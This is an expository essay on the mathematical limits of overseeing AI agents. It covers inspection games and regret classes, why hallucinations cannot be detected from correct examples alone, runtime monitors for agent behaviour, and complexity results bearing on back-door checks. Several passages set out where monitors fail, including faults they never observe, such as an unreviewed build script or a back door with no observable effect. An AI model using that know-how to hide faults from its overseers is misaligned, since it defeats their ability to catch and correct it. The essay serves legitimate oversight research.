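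The class of a game depends on which actions the overseer has to compare and which actions supply the evidence. Let p be the share of changes that are harmful. Two actions are neighbours if the best choice switches directly from one to the other at some value of p. To choose between neighbours, the overseer has to estimate the difference between their losses. It can do this if there is a number v(c, s) for each action c and signal s such that, for every outcome, the sum of v(c, s) over all actions c equals the difference in losses under that outcome, where s is the signal c would give.

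A game is globally observable if such numbers exist for every pair of neighbours. It is locally observable if, for each pair, the numbers can be zero for every action except the two neighbours and any action that ties with both at the switching point. Regret is zero if there are no neighbours. Otherwise, it grows as √T if the game is locally observable, T^(2/3) if it is only globally observable, and T if it is neither.

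### One game in all four classes

In the inspection game, the average loss per round is p for allowing, 1 − p for blocking and k for inspecting. With k = 0.3, allowing is best when p is below 0.3, blocking when p is above 0.7, and inspecting in between. Allowing and inspecting are neighbours, and the loss from allowing minus the loss from inspecting is 0.7 on a harmful change and −0.3 on a harmless one. An inspection reveals whether the change is harmful, so we can set v(inspect, harmful) = 0.7 and v(inspect, harmless) = −0.3, with zeros elsewhere. The same method works for inspecting and blocking, so the game is locally observable and regret grows as √T.

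With k = 0.6, inspecting is never the best choice. Allowing and blocking become neighbours at p = 0.5, and neither gives any signal. The overseer can compare them only by inspecting, which is worse than both. The game is therefore globally but not locally observable, and regret grows as T^(2/3).

At exactly k = 0.5, inspecting is as good as the other two actions at p = 0.5 and worse than one of them at every other p. Its signals count as local because of the tie, so the rate is still √T. Earlier versions of the classification left out cases like this, but Lattimore and Szepesvári included them.

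If the overseer can't inspect, a run of harmless changes looks the same as a run of harmful ones. A strategy that blocks a share q of the changes loses qT on the harmless run and (1 − q)T on the harmful one. At least one of these losses is T/2 or more, while the best fixed action would have lost nothing. If blocking causes no loss, the overseer can block everything and have zero regret. It can also have zero regret if inspecting causes no loss.

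| Version of the game | Observability | Regret grows as | At a million rounds, before constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking or inspection is free | No neighbours | 0 | 0 |
| k above 0 and up to 1/2 | Local | √T | 1,000 |
| k above 1/2 | Global only | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| No inspection | Neither | T | 1,000,000 |

A rough calculation shows where the two middle rates come from. Suppose p lies a small distance δ from a switching point. As with an opinion poll, finding out which side it is on takes about 1/δ² inspections. With k = 0.3 and p close to 0.3, each inspection loses only about δ more than the best action, so the search adds about 1/δ to regret. Never finding out adds at most about δT. The adversary does most damage where these are equal, at δ = 1/√T, which makes regret about √T. With k = 0.6, each inspection near p = 0.5 loses about 0.1 more than a guess, however small δ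 is. The search then adds about 0.1/δ², and balancing this against δT gives regret of about T^(2/3). There is no rate in between because the extra loss from an inspection either vanishes at the switching point or does not. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes the classes in similar terms, as games where the learner must give up a little to get information, must give up a lot, or cannot get it at all.

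### No jump at any fixed number of rounds

The classification puts k = 0.5 and k = 0.5001 in different classes, and over a million rounds the table gives 1,000 for one and 10,000 for the other. The actual regrets can't be that far apart. The signals don't depend on k, so the same strategies are available at both values. Over a million rounds, raising k by 0.0001 adds between 0 and 100 to the loss of any strategy and to the loss of the best fixed action, so regret changes by at most 100. The same argument works for any T and any small change in k, so at a fixed T the minimax regret is a continuous function of k.

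Only the growth rate of regret jumps at k = 1/2, and the jump can take a long time to show. By the rough calculation above, when k is slightly above 1/2, regret is about √T until T reaches 1/(k − 1/2)², and about (k − 1/2)^(1/3) times T^(2/3) after that. For a developer who receives 10,000 changes a year, the faster growth begins after about one year (10,000 rounds) if k = 0.51, and after about a hundred years (a million rounds) if k = 0.501. In the second case, the developer could not tell from ten years of records whether k was above or below 1/2.

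Constants can also outweigh the difference between classes. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) proves an explicit upper bound for most √T games. For a game with three actions and two signals, the bound is about 38,000 over a million rounds, well above the 10,000 listed in the table for the harder class. The true figure may be far lower, but a developer can't tell from the class alone which of two monitoring schemes will do better.

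The same paper implies that an overseer should never randomise between allowing and blocking when inspecting incurs less than half the loss of an error. Suppose k is 0.25 and the overseer is undecided about which to do. Tossing a coin incurs an average loss of 0.5 per round and reveals nothing, while inspecting incurs a loss of 0.25 and reveals the truth.

### Unequal costs and blind spots

The threshold of 1/2 comes from assuming that both errors are equally bad. If missing a harmful change has a loss of 1 and wrongly blocking a harmless one has a loss of b, allowing and blocking have the same expected loss at p = b/(1 + b), and k must be below that value for inspection to be strictly the best choice at any p. With b = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.01. A developer who considers a missed back door a hundred times as bad as a delayed feature is therefore in the T^(2/3) class unless the loss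 from an inspection is less than about 1% of the loss from a missed back door.

Real inspectors also make mistakes. In the earlier illustration, a reviewer with two hours per change missed 82% of the harmful ones. Such misses do limited harm if they are random and the overseer knows their rate, because the overseer can then estimate p by dividing the share of flagged changes by 0.18. The threshold for k falls from 0.5 to 0.09 because most inspections of a harmful change end in a wrong decision, but regret still grows more slowly than T.

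A blind spot is much worse. Suppose reviewers never open the build scripts, so an inspection gives the same signal for a harmless change as for one with a flaw in those scripts. Whatever the overseer does, it then can't distinguish a run of harmless changes from a run of build-script attacks. The game is neither locally nor globally observable, and regret grows linearly with T. A single kind of flaw that no available action can reveal puts the game in the hopeless class, however well the reviewers detect everything else.

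Low regret also doesn't mean that little harm gets through. When ten of 10,000 changes are harmful and all errors count equally, allowing everything is the best fixed action unless the loss from inspecting a change is close to zero. An overseer who allows everything then has zero regret but misses all ten harmful changes. The theorem measures the extra loss from not knowing in advance which fixed policy is best, and an overseer with an error tolerance ε may need a stricter guarantee. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that adapts to the monitor, because it assumes that the adversary fixes all the outcomes before the first round.

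The four classes carry over to some larger families of games. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) finds them in games whose losses are linear in an unknown parameter, and *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives matching conditions for linear games against an adversary. Both results require a finite number of actions. If the overseer can choose any point in a continuous set, the rate also depends on how curved the set is, and a full classification is an open problem. Shlegeris bases his view of oversight on the choice of how many hours to spend on each change. That choice is continuous, so the four-way division might not apply to it.

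### Learning from correct examples alone

In the inspection game, the overseer can learn the truth about any change by spending resources to inspect it. Other monitors have only examples of acceptable behaviour, such as a library of approved code or a collection of true statements. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether such a monitor can tell if a language model hallucinates, meaning it produces plausible but false statements.

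They build on a model of learning that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. A language is any set of strings, such as the true statements or the acceptable code changes. The learner knows a list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂ and so on. An adversary picks one of them, K, and presents its members one at a time. It can use any order and repeat members, but it must eventually present every one. After each example, the learner names a candidate. The learner identifies K in the limit if its answer is correct from some step onwards.

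Suppose Lᵢ consists of the multiples of i. The learner can name the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen, and this answer settles on i once i itself has appeared. (Karbasi and colleagues give this family as an example where detection is impossible, but that is a slip, since the rule just described identifies every language in it.)

Gold also found families that no learner can identify. Suppose the acceptable changes are either those of up to n lines, for some unknown n, or changes of any length. An adversary presents one-line changes until the learner names a limit of one line, then adds two-line changes until it names a limit of two, and so on. If the learner never names one of these limits, the adversary keeps presenting changes within it, and the learner fails to identify the true limit. Otherwise, the adversary presents changes of every length, so there is no limit, and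 the learner has given wrong answers infinitely often.

Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a learner can identify a collection of candidates exactly when each candidate K has a finite "tell-tale" set of members such that no other candidate containing the set lies strictly inside K. The candidate with no length limit has no such set, because any finite set of changes also fits some limit.

Karbasi and colleagues add a model whose possible outputs form a set G. The detector sees examples from K, can check whether any string belongs to G, and must settle correctly on whether all of G lies inside K. They prove that a detector exists exactly when a learner can identify the collection. One half of the proof is simple. Once the learner has settled on K, the detector searches through more and more strings for one that is in G but not in K.

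The other half turns a detector into a learner. At each step, the learner discards every candidate that lacks any of the examples seen so far. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if that candidate were the model's set of outputs, and names the first candidate that passes both tests. The examples eventually rule out candidates that lack some member of K, and the detector eventually rules out candidates with members outside K, so from some step on the learner always names K. Few infinite collections satisfy Angluin's condition, so detection from correct examples alone is usually impossible.

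The impossibility depends on having infinitely many candidates. Gold showed that a learner can identify the correct candidate in any finite collection. If the developer knows that the limit is either at most a million lines or absent, the learner can name the smallest limit that fits the changes seen so far, and conclude that there is no limit if a change longer than a million lines appears. Identification is then possible, but the learner may have to wait a very long time for such a change.

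With labelled errors, detection in the limit is possible for every countable collection. The adversary now presents every string in the domain, correctly labelled as inside or outside K, and the detector reports an error as soon as a string labelled as outside K is in G. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. That seems generous, because the detector in the proof waits until an expert has labelled one of the model's errors and doesn't generalise from the labels. The experts also have to be right every time. The case of noisy labels remains open, as does the number of labelled errors a detector needs.

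### Why "in the limit" gives no deadline

Success in the limit means that the learner gives only finitely many wrong answers. The last one may come after ten examples or ten trillion, depending on K and the order of the examples, and the learner cannot tell when it has given its last wrong answer. A detector that has reported no errors so far may be right, or it may not yet have received its first labelled error.

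Drawing the examples at random doesn't remove this difficulty. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) apply the theory of learning rates from the previous part to identification. Apart from trivial collections, they find only two cases. If Angluin's condition holds, some learner's probability of naming the wrong language after n examples falls at a rate arbitrarily close to e^(−n). If the condition fails, every learner has some distribution on which its error probability doesn't go to zero. Even when the condition holds, the constants depend on the unknown distribution, so a developer can't use the rate to decide when to stop.

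In this setting, generating correct outputs can be easier than checking them, so the usual argument for oversight, that checking a solution is easier than finding one, fails. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for every countable collection of infinite languages, some algorithm that sees only correct examples eventually produces only new members of K. When the examples fit several candidate languages, the algorithm can switch to a narrower one, since everything in a subset of K is correct. A detector, however, must separate all of K from everything outside it. The generator's outputs are correct but leave out much of K. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for a broad class of generators, including models that write one token at a time, covering all of K without errors is again as hard as identification.

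*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that can detect when they have succeeded. A generator is stable if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing and is correct. Certifiability is strictly harder to achieve, because the generator must also issue a certificate at some point, and only when its outputs are correct under every candidate that fits the examples.

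To illustrate the difference, suppose a system has an endless numbered list of commands, exactly one of which is forbidden, and the learner sees only permitted commands. It can guess that the forbidden command is the lowest-numbered one it has not yet seen. This guess is eventually right and stays right, so the learner can generate stably. But at every step, any unseen command might be the forbidden one, so the learner can never issue a certificate. If the learner may ask whether particular commands are permitted, it can go down the list until a "no" identifies the forbidden one. Mansouri and colleagues show that with such questions, stability is always achievable for countable collections, but certification is still sometimes impossible.

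### Different evidence and looser standards

The forbidden-command example is also sensitive to errors. If even one observation may be wrong, the adversary can present every command, including the forbidden one, and the learner can't identify it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, study observations that are pairs of items with different labels, where the learner doesn't know which item has which label. Every correct pair must contain the forbidden command, so two different correct pairs reveal it, and the learner can find it despite any finite number of wrong pairs. But if the number of wrong pairs has no upper limit, an adversary can make any two candidates indistinguishable, even if wrong pairs become so rare that only two or three occur in the first million. Random errors do less damage, because a learner can often average them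 out.

In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026), each example comes with a trace, a sequence of colours that annotates the string step by step. With one more colour than there are letters in the alphabet, some choice of colourings makes every countable collection identifiable. Whenever one candidate language lies inside another, their colourings disagree on at least one string in the smaller one, so a learner that has guessed too large a language eventually sees a colour that doesn't fit. A learner that can identify K can also detect errors, so traces remove the barrier to detection too. This works because each trace follows a known scheme designed for the purpose. A language model's written reasoning follows no such scheme, and how much it helps an overseer has to be measured.

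Another approach is to tolerate errors at a limited rate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) constructs, for every rate β above 0 and up to 1, a collection from which an algorithm can generate with a long-run error rate of β but no lower. This replaces the yes-or-no question of whether generation is possible with a continuous scale of error rates. However, these collections are all uncountable, and any list of rules that people could write down is countable, so the scale has more to do with the structure of the theory than with actual models. Karbasi and colleagues suggest a similar relaxation for detectors, which would only have to determine whether the share of hallucinations exceeds some limit, but they leave open whether this is easier.

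### What a finite run can settle

A monitor may also be asked about the course of a single run, for example whether an agent ever contacts an unknown server or always answers its alarms. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that studies monitors for running systems, treats a run as an infinite sequence of events because a server or an agent may have no fixed stopping time. The monitor sees only a finite beginning of that sequence, called a prefix.

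*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) gives such a monitor three possible verdicts. It outputs "true" if every continuation of the prefix satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls a prefix definitive in either of the first two cases.

| Property of the run | Can a prefix prove a violation? | Can a prefix prove compliance? |
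| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent never contacts an unknown server | Yes | No |
| It eventually deletes its temporary credentials | No | Yes |
| It eventually answers every alarm | No | No |

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) defines a safety property as one where every violating run has a prefix that proves the violation. The rule about unknown servers is an example. In a co-safety property, such as deleting the credentials, every complying run has a prefix that proves compliance. In a liveness property, no prefix rules out compliance. Deleting the credentials and answering every alarm are both liveness properties, since the agent could always comply later. No prefix can prove compliance with the alarm rule either, because a new alarm might go unanswered forever.

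Alpern and Schneider showed in the 1980s that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property, and Amjad and colleagues give a new, computer-checked proof. For example, a rule might require that an agent not leave its sandbox before a person approves its release (the safety part) and that someone eventually approves it (the liveness part). A monitor can catch a violation of the safety part but not of the liveness part.

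A deadline turns many liveness properties into safety properties. If the agent has to answer each alarm within ten minutes, a prefix in which an alarm goes unanswered for eleven minutes proves a violation. Developers can therefore often choose rules that a monitor can enforce, although the monitor will sometimes flag an agent that was merely slow.

Monitors for safety properties can give only negative or inconclusive verdicts, according to *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021). After a year without an alarm, the verdict is still "?", meaning inconclusive. That year may be good statistical evidence that the agent behaves well under the same conditions, but it doesn't prove that the agent will behave well the next day.

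The word "monitorable" has several definitions. According to *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023), an early one covered only a class of safety properties, and a more popular one takes account of both truth and falsehood. Under the popular definition, a property is monitorable if, after any prefix, some continuation would lead to a verdict. This requirement is weak enough to be met by the rule that an agent never contacts an unknown server and also answers every alarm. The agent could always contact an unknown server, which would prove a violation, but the monitor can never catch it leaving an alarm unanswered.

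A monitor with a model of the system can settle questions that it couldn't settle from observation alone. In an example from Bollig, a system eventually produces either a reset or an error, never both, and then runs normally forever. A monitor that sees the reset can declare that no error will ever occur, but only because it has a model of the system. Nobody has a reliable model of an AI agent that rules out later misbehaviour.

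Bollig also considers faults that the monitor cannot observe directly. Suppose an agent secretly installs a back door:

- If strange network traffic always starts two steps later, the monitor detects the back door with a fixed delay.
- If installing it leaves a gap in the log at that moment, the monitor detects it at once from the missing entry.
- If the traffic always starts eventually but can wait any number of steps, the monitor detects every back door, but nobody can say by when.
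- If nothing observable ever changes, the monitor never detects it.

When the traffic can be delayed, the monitor is certain to detect the fault eventually, but there is no limit on how long this takes, as with learning in the limit. When a fault changes nothing observable, the monitor can't detect it, just as a reviewer who never opens the build scripts can't find a fault in them. Security researchers call this opacity and sometimes want it, for example to keep a secret from an eavesdropper. In both the run and the inspection game, the sharp distinction is between faults that change what the monitor sees and faults that don't. The time and resources needed to detect the visible faults can vary continuously.

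Runtime monitoring also partly avoids the limits that Turing and Rice proved, because a monitor that recognises a password leak can report one when it happens. If it checks each action before it takes effect, it can stop the run before the violation. This works only if the monitor can recognise a violation. It is easy to recognise a connection to a server that isn't on an approved list. The rule "never submit code with a back door" is harder to enforce, because the monitor must work out whether any of the 2ⁿ settings of the switches opens one, and it may lack the computing time to do so even with access to every line of the code.

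## Computational complexity: easy problems, hard problems and those between

The time needed to check 2ⁿ switch settings for a back door depends on the rules that connect the switches. Mathematicians have proved that every problem in one large family of this kind is either in P or NP-complete.

### Rules about switches

A constraint satisfaction problem has variables and constraints, each of which allows only certain combinations of values for a few of the variables. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every constraint. These problems differ in the types of constraint they permit. In 2-SAT, each constraint is a clause with two parts joined by "or", such as "A is on or B is off". In 3-SAT, each clause has three parts.

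Thomas Schaefer proved in 1978 that every such problem with on/off variables is in P or NP-complete. A problem is in P if all its constraint types fit the same row of the table below, and NP-complete otherwise.

| What the constraints have in common | Example | Operation that combines solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They allow everything to be off | At most one of A, B and C is on | Turn everything off |
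| They allow everything to be on | At least one of A, B and C is on | Turn everything on |
| They are clauses with at most one "on" part | If A and B are on, so is C | Keep on what is on in both of two solutions |
| They are clauses with at most one "off" part | If A is on, so is B or C | Keep on what is on in either of two solutions |
| They are clauses with at most two parts | A or B is on | Take the majority of three solutions |
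| They fix whether a count is odd or even | An even number of A, B and C are on | Keep on what is on in an odd number of three solutions |

Each operation in the last column is applied one switch at a time, and applying it to solutions always gives a solution. For example, if three settings all satisfy "A or B is on", so does their majority setting, which gives each switch the value it has in at least two of the three. Each of the three has A or B on, so at least one of these two switches is on in two or more of them and is therefore on in the majority setting.

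The operation limits how complicated the set of solutions can be. In 2-SAT, the combinations that each pair of variables can take determine the whole set. A program can therefore list the allowed combinations for each pair and repeatedly delete any that leave some third variable with no allowed value. If no list ends up empty, a solution exists. With 60 switches, the lists have at most 7,080 entries in total, while a full search has to try 2⁶⁰ settings.

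None of the six operations works for 3-SAT. For example, suppose one setting has only A on, another only B, and another only C. All three satisfy "A or B or C is on", but the majority value of each variable is off, so the combined setting doesn't. The only operations that preserve every 3-SAT clause are those that return one of the solutions they were given.

Operations also explain why no problem is intermediate. If every operation that preserves a problem's constraints also preserves some further constraint, the problem can express that constraint with the help of extra variables. A problem whose only operations are copies can therefore express 3-SAT clauses, which makes it NP-complete. Allowing an operation that flips every switch doesn't make the problem easier. Emil Post's 1941 classification of on/off operations shows that any collection that goes beyond copying and flipping yields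 one of the six operations in the table.

Easy constraint types can combine into a hard problem. Problems with only two-literal clauses are easy, and so are problems with only parity constraints (which require an odd or even number of variables to be true). But the only operations that preserve both types are those that copy one of their inputs, so a problem that allows both is NP-complete.

Tomás Feder and Moshe Vardi conjectured in 1993 that the same division holds when variables can take any finite number of values, and Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved it in 2017. They showed that a problem is in P if some operation for combining solutions preserves its constraints and passes a test. The test is that when all but one of the solutions give a variable the same value, the result does not depend on which solution differs. Taking the majority value passes, but copying the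 first solution fails. If no operation that preserves the constraints passes, the problem is NP-complete. If the constraints require neighbours to have different colours, such an operation exists with two colours but not with three or more.

The theorem assumes that any two points can be neighbours, so it doesn't cover restrictions on how constraints are arranged. Such restrictions can make a hard problem trivial. Four-colouring an arbitrary network is NP-complete, but four colours are always enough for a flat map. The theorem also doesn't describe typical instances, such as random 3-SAT formulas, which have their own threshold. It applies only when variables can take finitely many values. Manuel Bodirsky and Martin Grohe showed in 2008 that with infinitely many values, every yes-or-no problem is equivalent to some constraint problem, so no dichotomy can hold.

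### Difficulty without gaps

Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that if P differs from NP, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete. A later version of the proof, by Russell Impagliazzo, starts from SAT and adds blank symbols to the end of each formula. This padding makes the problem easier by the standard measure, which compares running time to input length. Padding formulas of length n to length n⁴ leaves the problem NP-complete, while padding them to length 2ⁿ lets even a search through every setting of the variables finish in polynomial time. The proof uses an intermediate length, n^h, where h grows without limit but extremely slowly.

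If this padded problem were NP-complete, some reduction would turn ordinary formulas of length n into padded ones of length, say, n². Once h exceeds 4, the formula inside the padding has length at most √n. Repeating the reduction would shrink a formula of a million symbols to a thousand and then to about 32, so SAT would be in P. To keep the padded problem out of P, the construction goes through a list of all polynomial-time algorithms and raises h only after finding an input on which the next algorithm fails. If some algorithm never failed, h would stop growing, the padding would be polynomial, and SAT would again be in P.

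The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, gives an even finer gradation and doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. For any exponents a and b with 1 ≤ a < b, some problem can be solved in time n^b but not in time n^a. For example, suppose a program takes the text of another program, runs that other program on the same text for n² steps, and returns the opposite answer. No program that finishes within n² steps can give the same answers on every input, because on its own text it would have to return the opposite of what it returns. Running a program while counting its steps takes only slightly longer than running it alone, so time n^2.1 is enough to solve this problem.

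This theorem applies directly to an overseer with less computing power than the agent. An overseer can't always predict the result of a program's T steps in √T steps, because that would contradict the theorem. In the worst case, it needs nearly as much time as the program does. The time it needs rises steadily with T, and prediction doesn't suddenly become impossible at any value of T.

### What would put oversight in a restricted family

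Dichotomies therefore apply to restricted families of problems. The one for constraint problems requires a fixed, finite list of constraint types, which a developer could impose on part of a review. Suppose the agent may describe dependencies between switches only with rules such as "if A and B are on, so is C". Checking whether the rules permit some dangerous combination then takes polynomial time. Schaefer's theorem also determines which other rule types the developer can add while keeping the check polynomial. Adding "A or B is on", for instance, would make it NP-complete.

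Unlike such rules, the lines of a 4,000-line program can compute anything, so deciding whether some setting opens a back door is already NP-complete, even if the program always stops quickly. In real code, most modules depend on only a few others, but this limits how the constraints are arranged, not what types they can be. A dichotomy for code review would need something like the combining operations, a way to merge acceptable changes so that the result is always acceptable. Ordinary code has no such guarantee, because two patches that are harmless separately can open a security hole together.

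### Problems that stop just short

Ladner's intermediate problems are artificial, and most problems studied for other reasons have turned out to be in P or NP-complete. *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* (Aaronson, 2014) argues that this pattern is strong evidence that P and NP differ. Researchers have shown that tens of thousands of problems are in P and that tens of thousands are NP-complete. They have repeatedly found cases where a slightly different number would have proved P = NP, but they have never found a problem that is both NP-complete and in P.

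One of his examples is Set Cover. Suppose a developer wants the fewest tests that together cover all n modules of a program. A simple method repeatedly picks the test that covers the most modules still uncovered. It needs at most about ln n times the minimum number of tests, or about seven times for 1,000 modules. Other researchers proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of this factor, such as 0.99 ln n, is NP-hard. The two results meet at ln n, although their proofs are unrelated. If either result were slightly stronger, P would equal NP.

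Max Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, did not fit this pattern in 2014. As Lipton (2014) noted in *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?*, algorithms could guarantee 0.878 of the best possible number of links, but hardness had been proved only for guarantees above 0.941. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many optimisation problems, the proof shows it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard method. That method gives the 0.878 guarantee for Max Cut, so the gap has closed. Unique Games, which Aaronson listed in 2014 among the few problems classed as neither easy nor hard, is now classed as hard.

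A round number is not enough to show that an algorithm has reached such a boundary. When distances obey the triangle inequality, a method from 1976 finds a tour of cities at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. According to *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), some people thought 1.5 was the limit and tried to prove that beating it would make P equal NP. In 2020 Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan lowered the ratio by 1/10³⁶. The evidence for a boundary is stronger for Set Cover because there is also a proof that approximating it more closely is hard.

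Lipton, who is agnostic about P versus NP, objects that mathematicians have often guessed wrong about famous problems. He also quotes the physicist Aram Harrow's observation that most known fast algorithms rely on a few kinds of structure. Perhaps no other kinds exist, or perhaps researchers keep finding the same ones because they all learned similar mathematics. These objections weaken the argument from failed attempts more than the argument from near misses, since a shared education doesn't explain why the algorithms and the hardness proofs keep arriving at the same number.

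Aaronson also drew the stronger conclusion that 3-SAT probably needs time cⁿ for some constant c above 1. He and two colleagues had an algorithm for certain games that took time N^(log N) on a game of size N, and a way to turn a 3-SAT formula into a game of size about 2^√n. Together these solve 3-SAT in about 2ⁿ steps, which is no faster than trying every setting of the variables. A moderately faster algorithm or smaller games would have greatly reduced that number. Lipton pointed out at the time that P could differ from NP even if 3-SAT took far less than exponential time.

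### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

Aaronson's stronger conclusion was essentially the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) states that for every ε above zero, there is some k for which the problem with k-part clauses can't be solved in time 2^((1−ε)n). In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2016), Fortnow admitted that nobody could be fully confident of SETH, but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove it soon. As of August 2026, the fastest known algorithm for 3-SAT took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*.

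Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes ETH by giving an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found its core on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26. As Fortnow describes on Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length, so it also refutes SETH. It runs in time 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Both algorithms also count the solutions, and both companies had their results checked in Lean, a proof checker. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and a month later John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another.

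Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm saves nothing on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat clause learning, the method behind practical SAT programs. The near miss in Aaronson's games was too imprecise to rule out so small a saving. The near miss may still be good evidence that 3-SAT has no algorithm with an exponent such as √n.

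### Which results lost their support

Researchers had combined ETH and SETH with reductions to derive precise running times for many other problems.

| Claim | Basis | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-SAT and three-colouring are NP-complete | Proof | Unchanged |
| Every constraint problem with finitely many values is in P or NP-complete | Proof | Unchanged |
| 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | Still a conjecture |
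| Finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes time 2^(cn) | ETH | Unsupported |
| For a group of k mutual friends, the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to k | ETH | Unsupported |
| Counting the edits that separate two texts of length n takes about n² steps | SETH | Unsupported |
| 3SUM takes about n² steps | Conjecture | False |

An unsupported claim may still be true, because a reduction from 3-SAT to another problem doesn't turn a faster 3-SAT algorithm into a faster one for that problem. On the Computational Complexity blog, Gasarch counts 15 to 20 problems with reductions both to and from 3SUM, so they all now have faster algorithms too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) lists several more hypotheses that known reductions also refute.

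NP-completeness results still hold because they rest on reductions, which remain valid however long 3-SAT takes to solve. The dichotomy theorems combine polynomial-time algorithms for the easy problems with reductions for the hard ones. They would remain true even if P equalled NP, although the hard problems would then be in P too. The new algorithms are far from showing that P equals NP, since their running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

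### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network, and he sees no good approach. He compares using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, and that proving the best way to stack spheres also required ruling out every alternative, which mathematicians eventually did.

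The best reason to expect progress is a proof of an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. The permanent of an n × n table of numbers is a sum of products, each with one entry from every row and column. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half the products, and can be computed in polynomial time. Anthropic's AI proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial (*VP ≠ VNP*, Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). OpenAI's AI proved a slightly weaker bound the same day. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had treated the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

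Anthropic's bound is 2 to the power c·(log n)^(4/3), for some constant c. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, that is about three million operations, while the best known method takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The permanent is therefore not easy, but the proof doesn't settle whether it is slightly harder than polynomial or fully exponential. A proof of P ≠ NP could leave the same question open for SAT.

The next day, OpenAI's AI proved that the exponent for multiplying matrices is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had often heard colleagues say, with extreme confidence, that it was 2. He had not expected a proof of any value above 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP, which he now thinks is not far off. Experts can thus be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic about how fast an algorithm can be.

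### Claims that rest on conjectures

Gasarch's notes from before the refutations also point to some conjectures being better supported than others. For P ≠ NP, he had evidence beyond failed attempts to refute it, because the Cook–Levin theorem shows that a fast algorithm for SAT would make all of NP easy. He wished for a similar theorem behind ETH and the conjectures about 3SUM and shortest paths, but had none. Those three turned out to be false, while P ≠ NP has not been refuted. The sample is small, but it suggests asking what else would have to be true if a conjecture were false. The more improbable those consequences are, the better the conjecture supports a claim that oversight is infeasible.

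A claim of infeasibility should also rest on the weakest assumption that supports it. Suppose someone argues from ETH that no reviewer can rule out back doors in every program with n switches, because the work grows as 2^(cn). That argument failed in October 2026, but the claim that no method does it in polynomial time still stands, because it needs only P ≠ NP. The reviewer's position is hardly any better, since only the growth rate in the original claim had to be given up.

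Proving the conjecture is difficult. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, examined a published article that claimed to prove an exponential lower bound for SAT, and therefore P ≠ NP. They found that the proof relies on an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. The refutation of SETH has since shown that the bound itself is false for clauses of any fixed length.

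A developer could not learn from a proof of P ≠ NP whether anyone can check a particular program with 60 switches. P ≠ NP is a claim about how running time grows as n increases without limit, and it is compatible with a method that checks every program of that size in a minute. P could also equal NP while the fastest algorithm takes n^1000 steps, which would be useless for 60 switches. To find out whether the program can be checked, the developer would have to run a SAT solver on it.

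## Certifying that a model is safe

A safety certificate for an AI model would guarantee either that the model is safe on every input or that it is unsafe on at most a share ε of inputs. A SAT solver can sometimes give the first kind of guarantee, for example by proving that no setting of 60 switches opens a back door. Three results limit such certificates. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, coNP-hardness concerns exact checks on finite networks, and a short calculation gives the number of tests needed to rule out rare failures. Each result has its own assumptions, and some arguments that certification is impossible claim more than those assumptions support.

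### Rice's theorem

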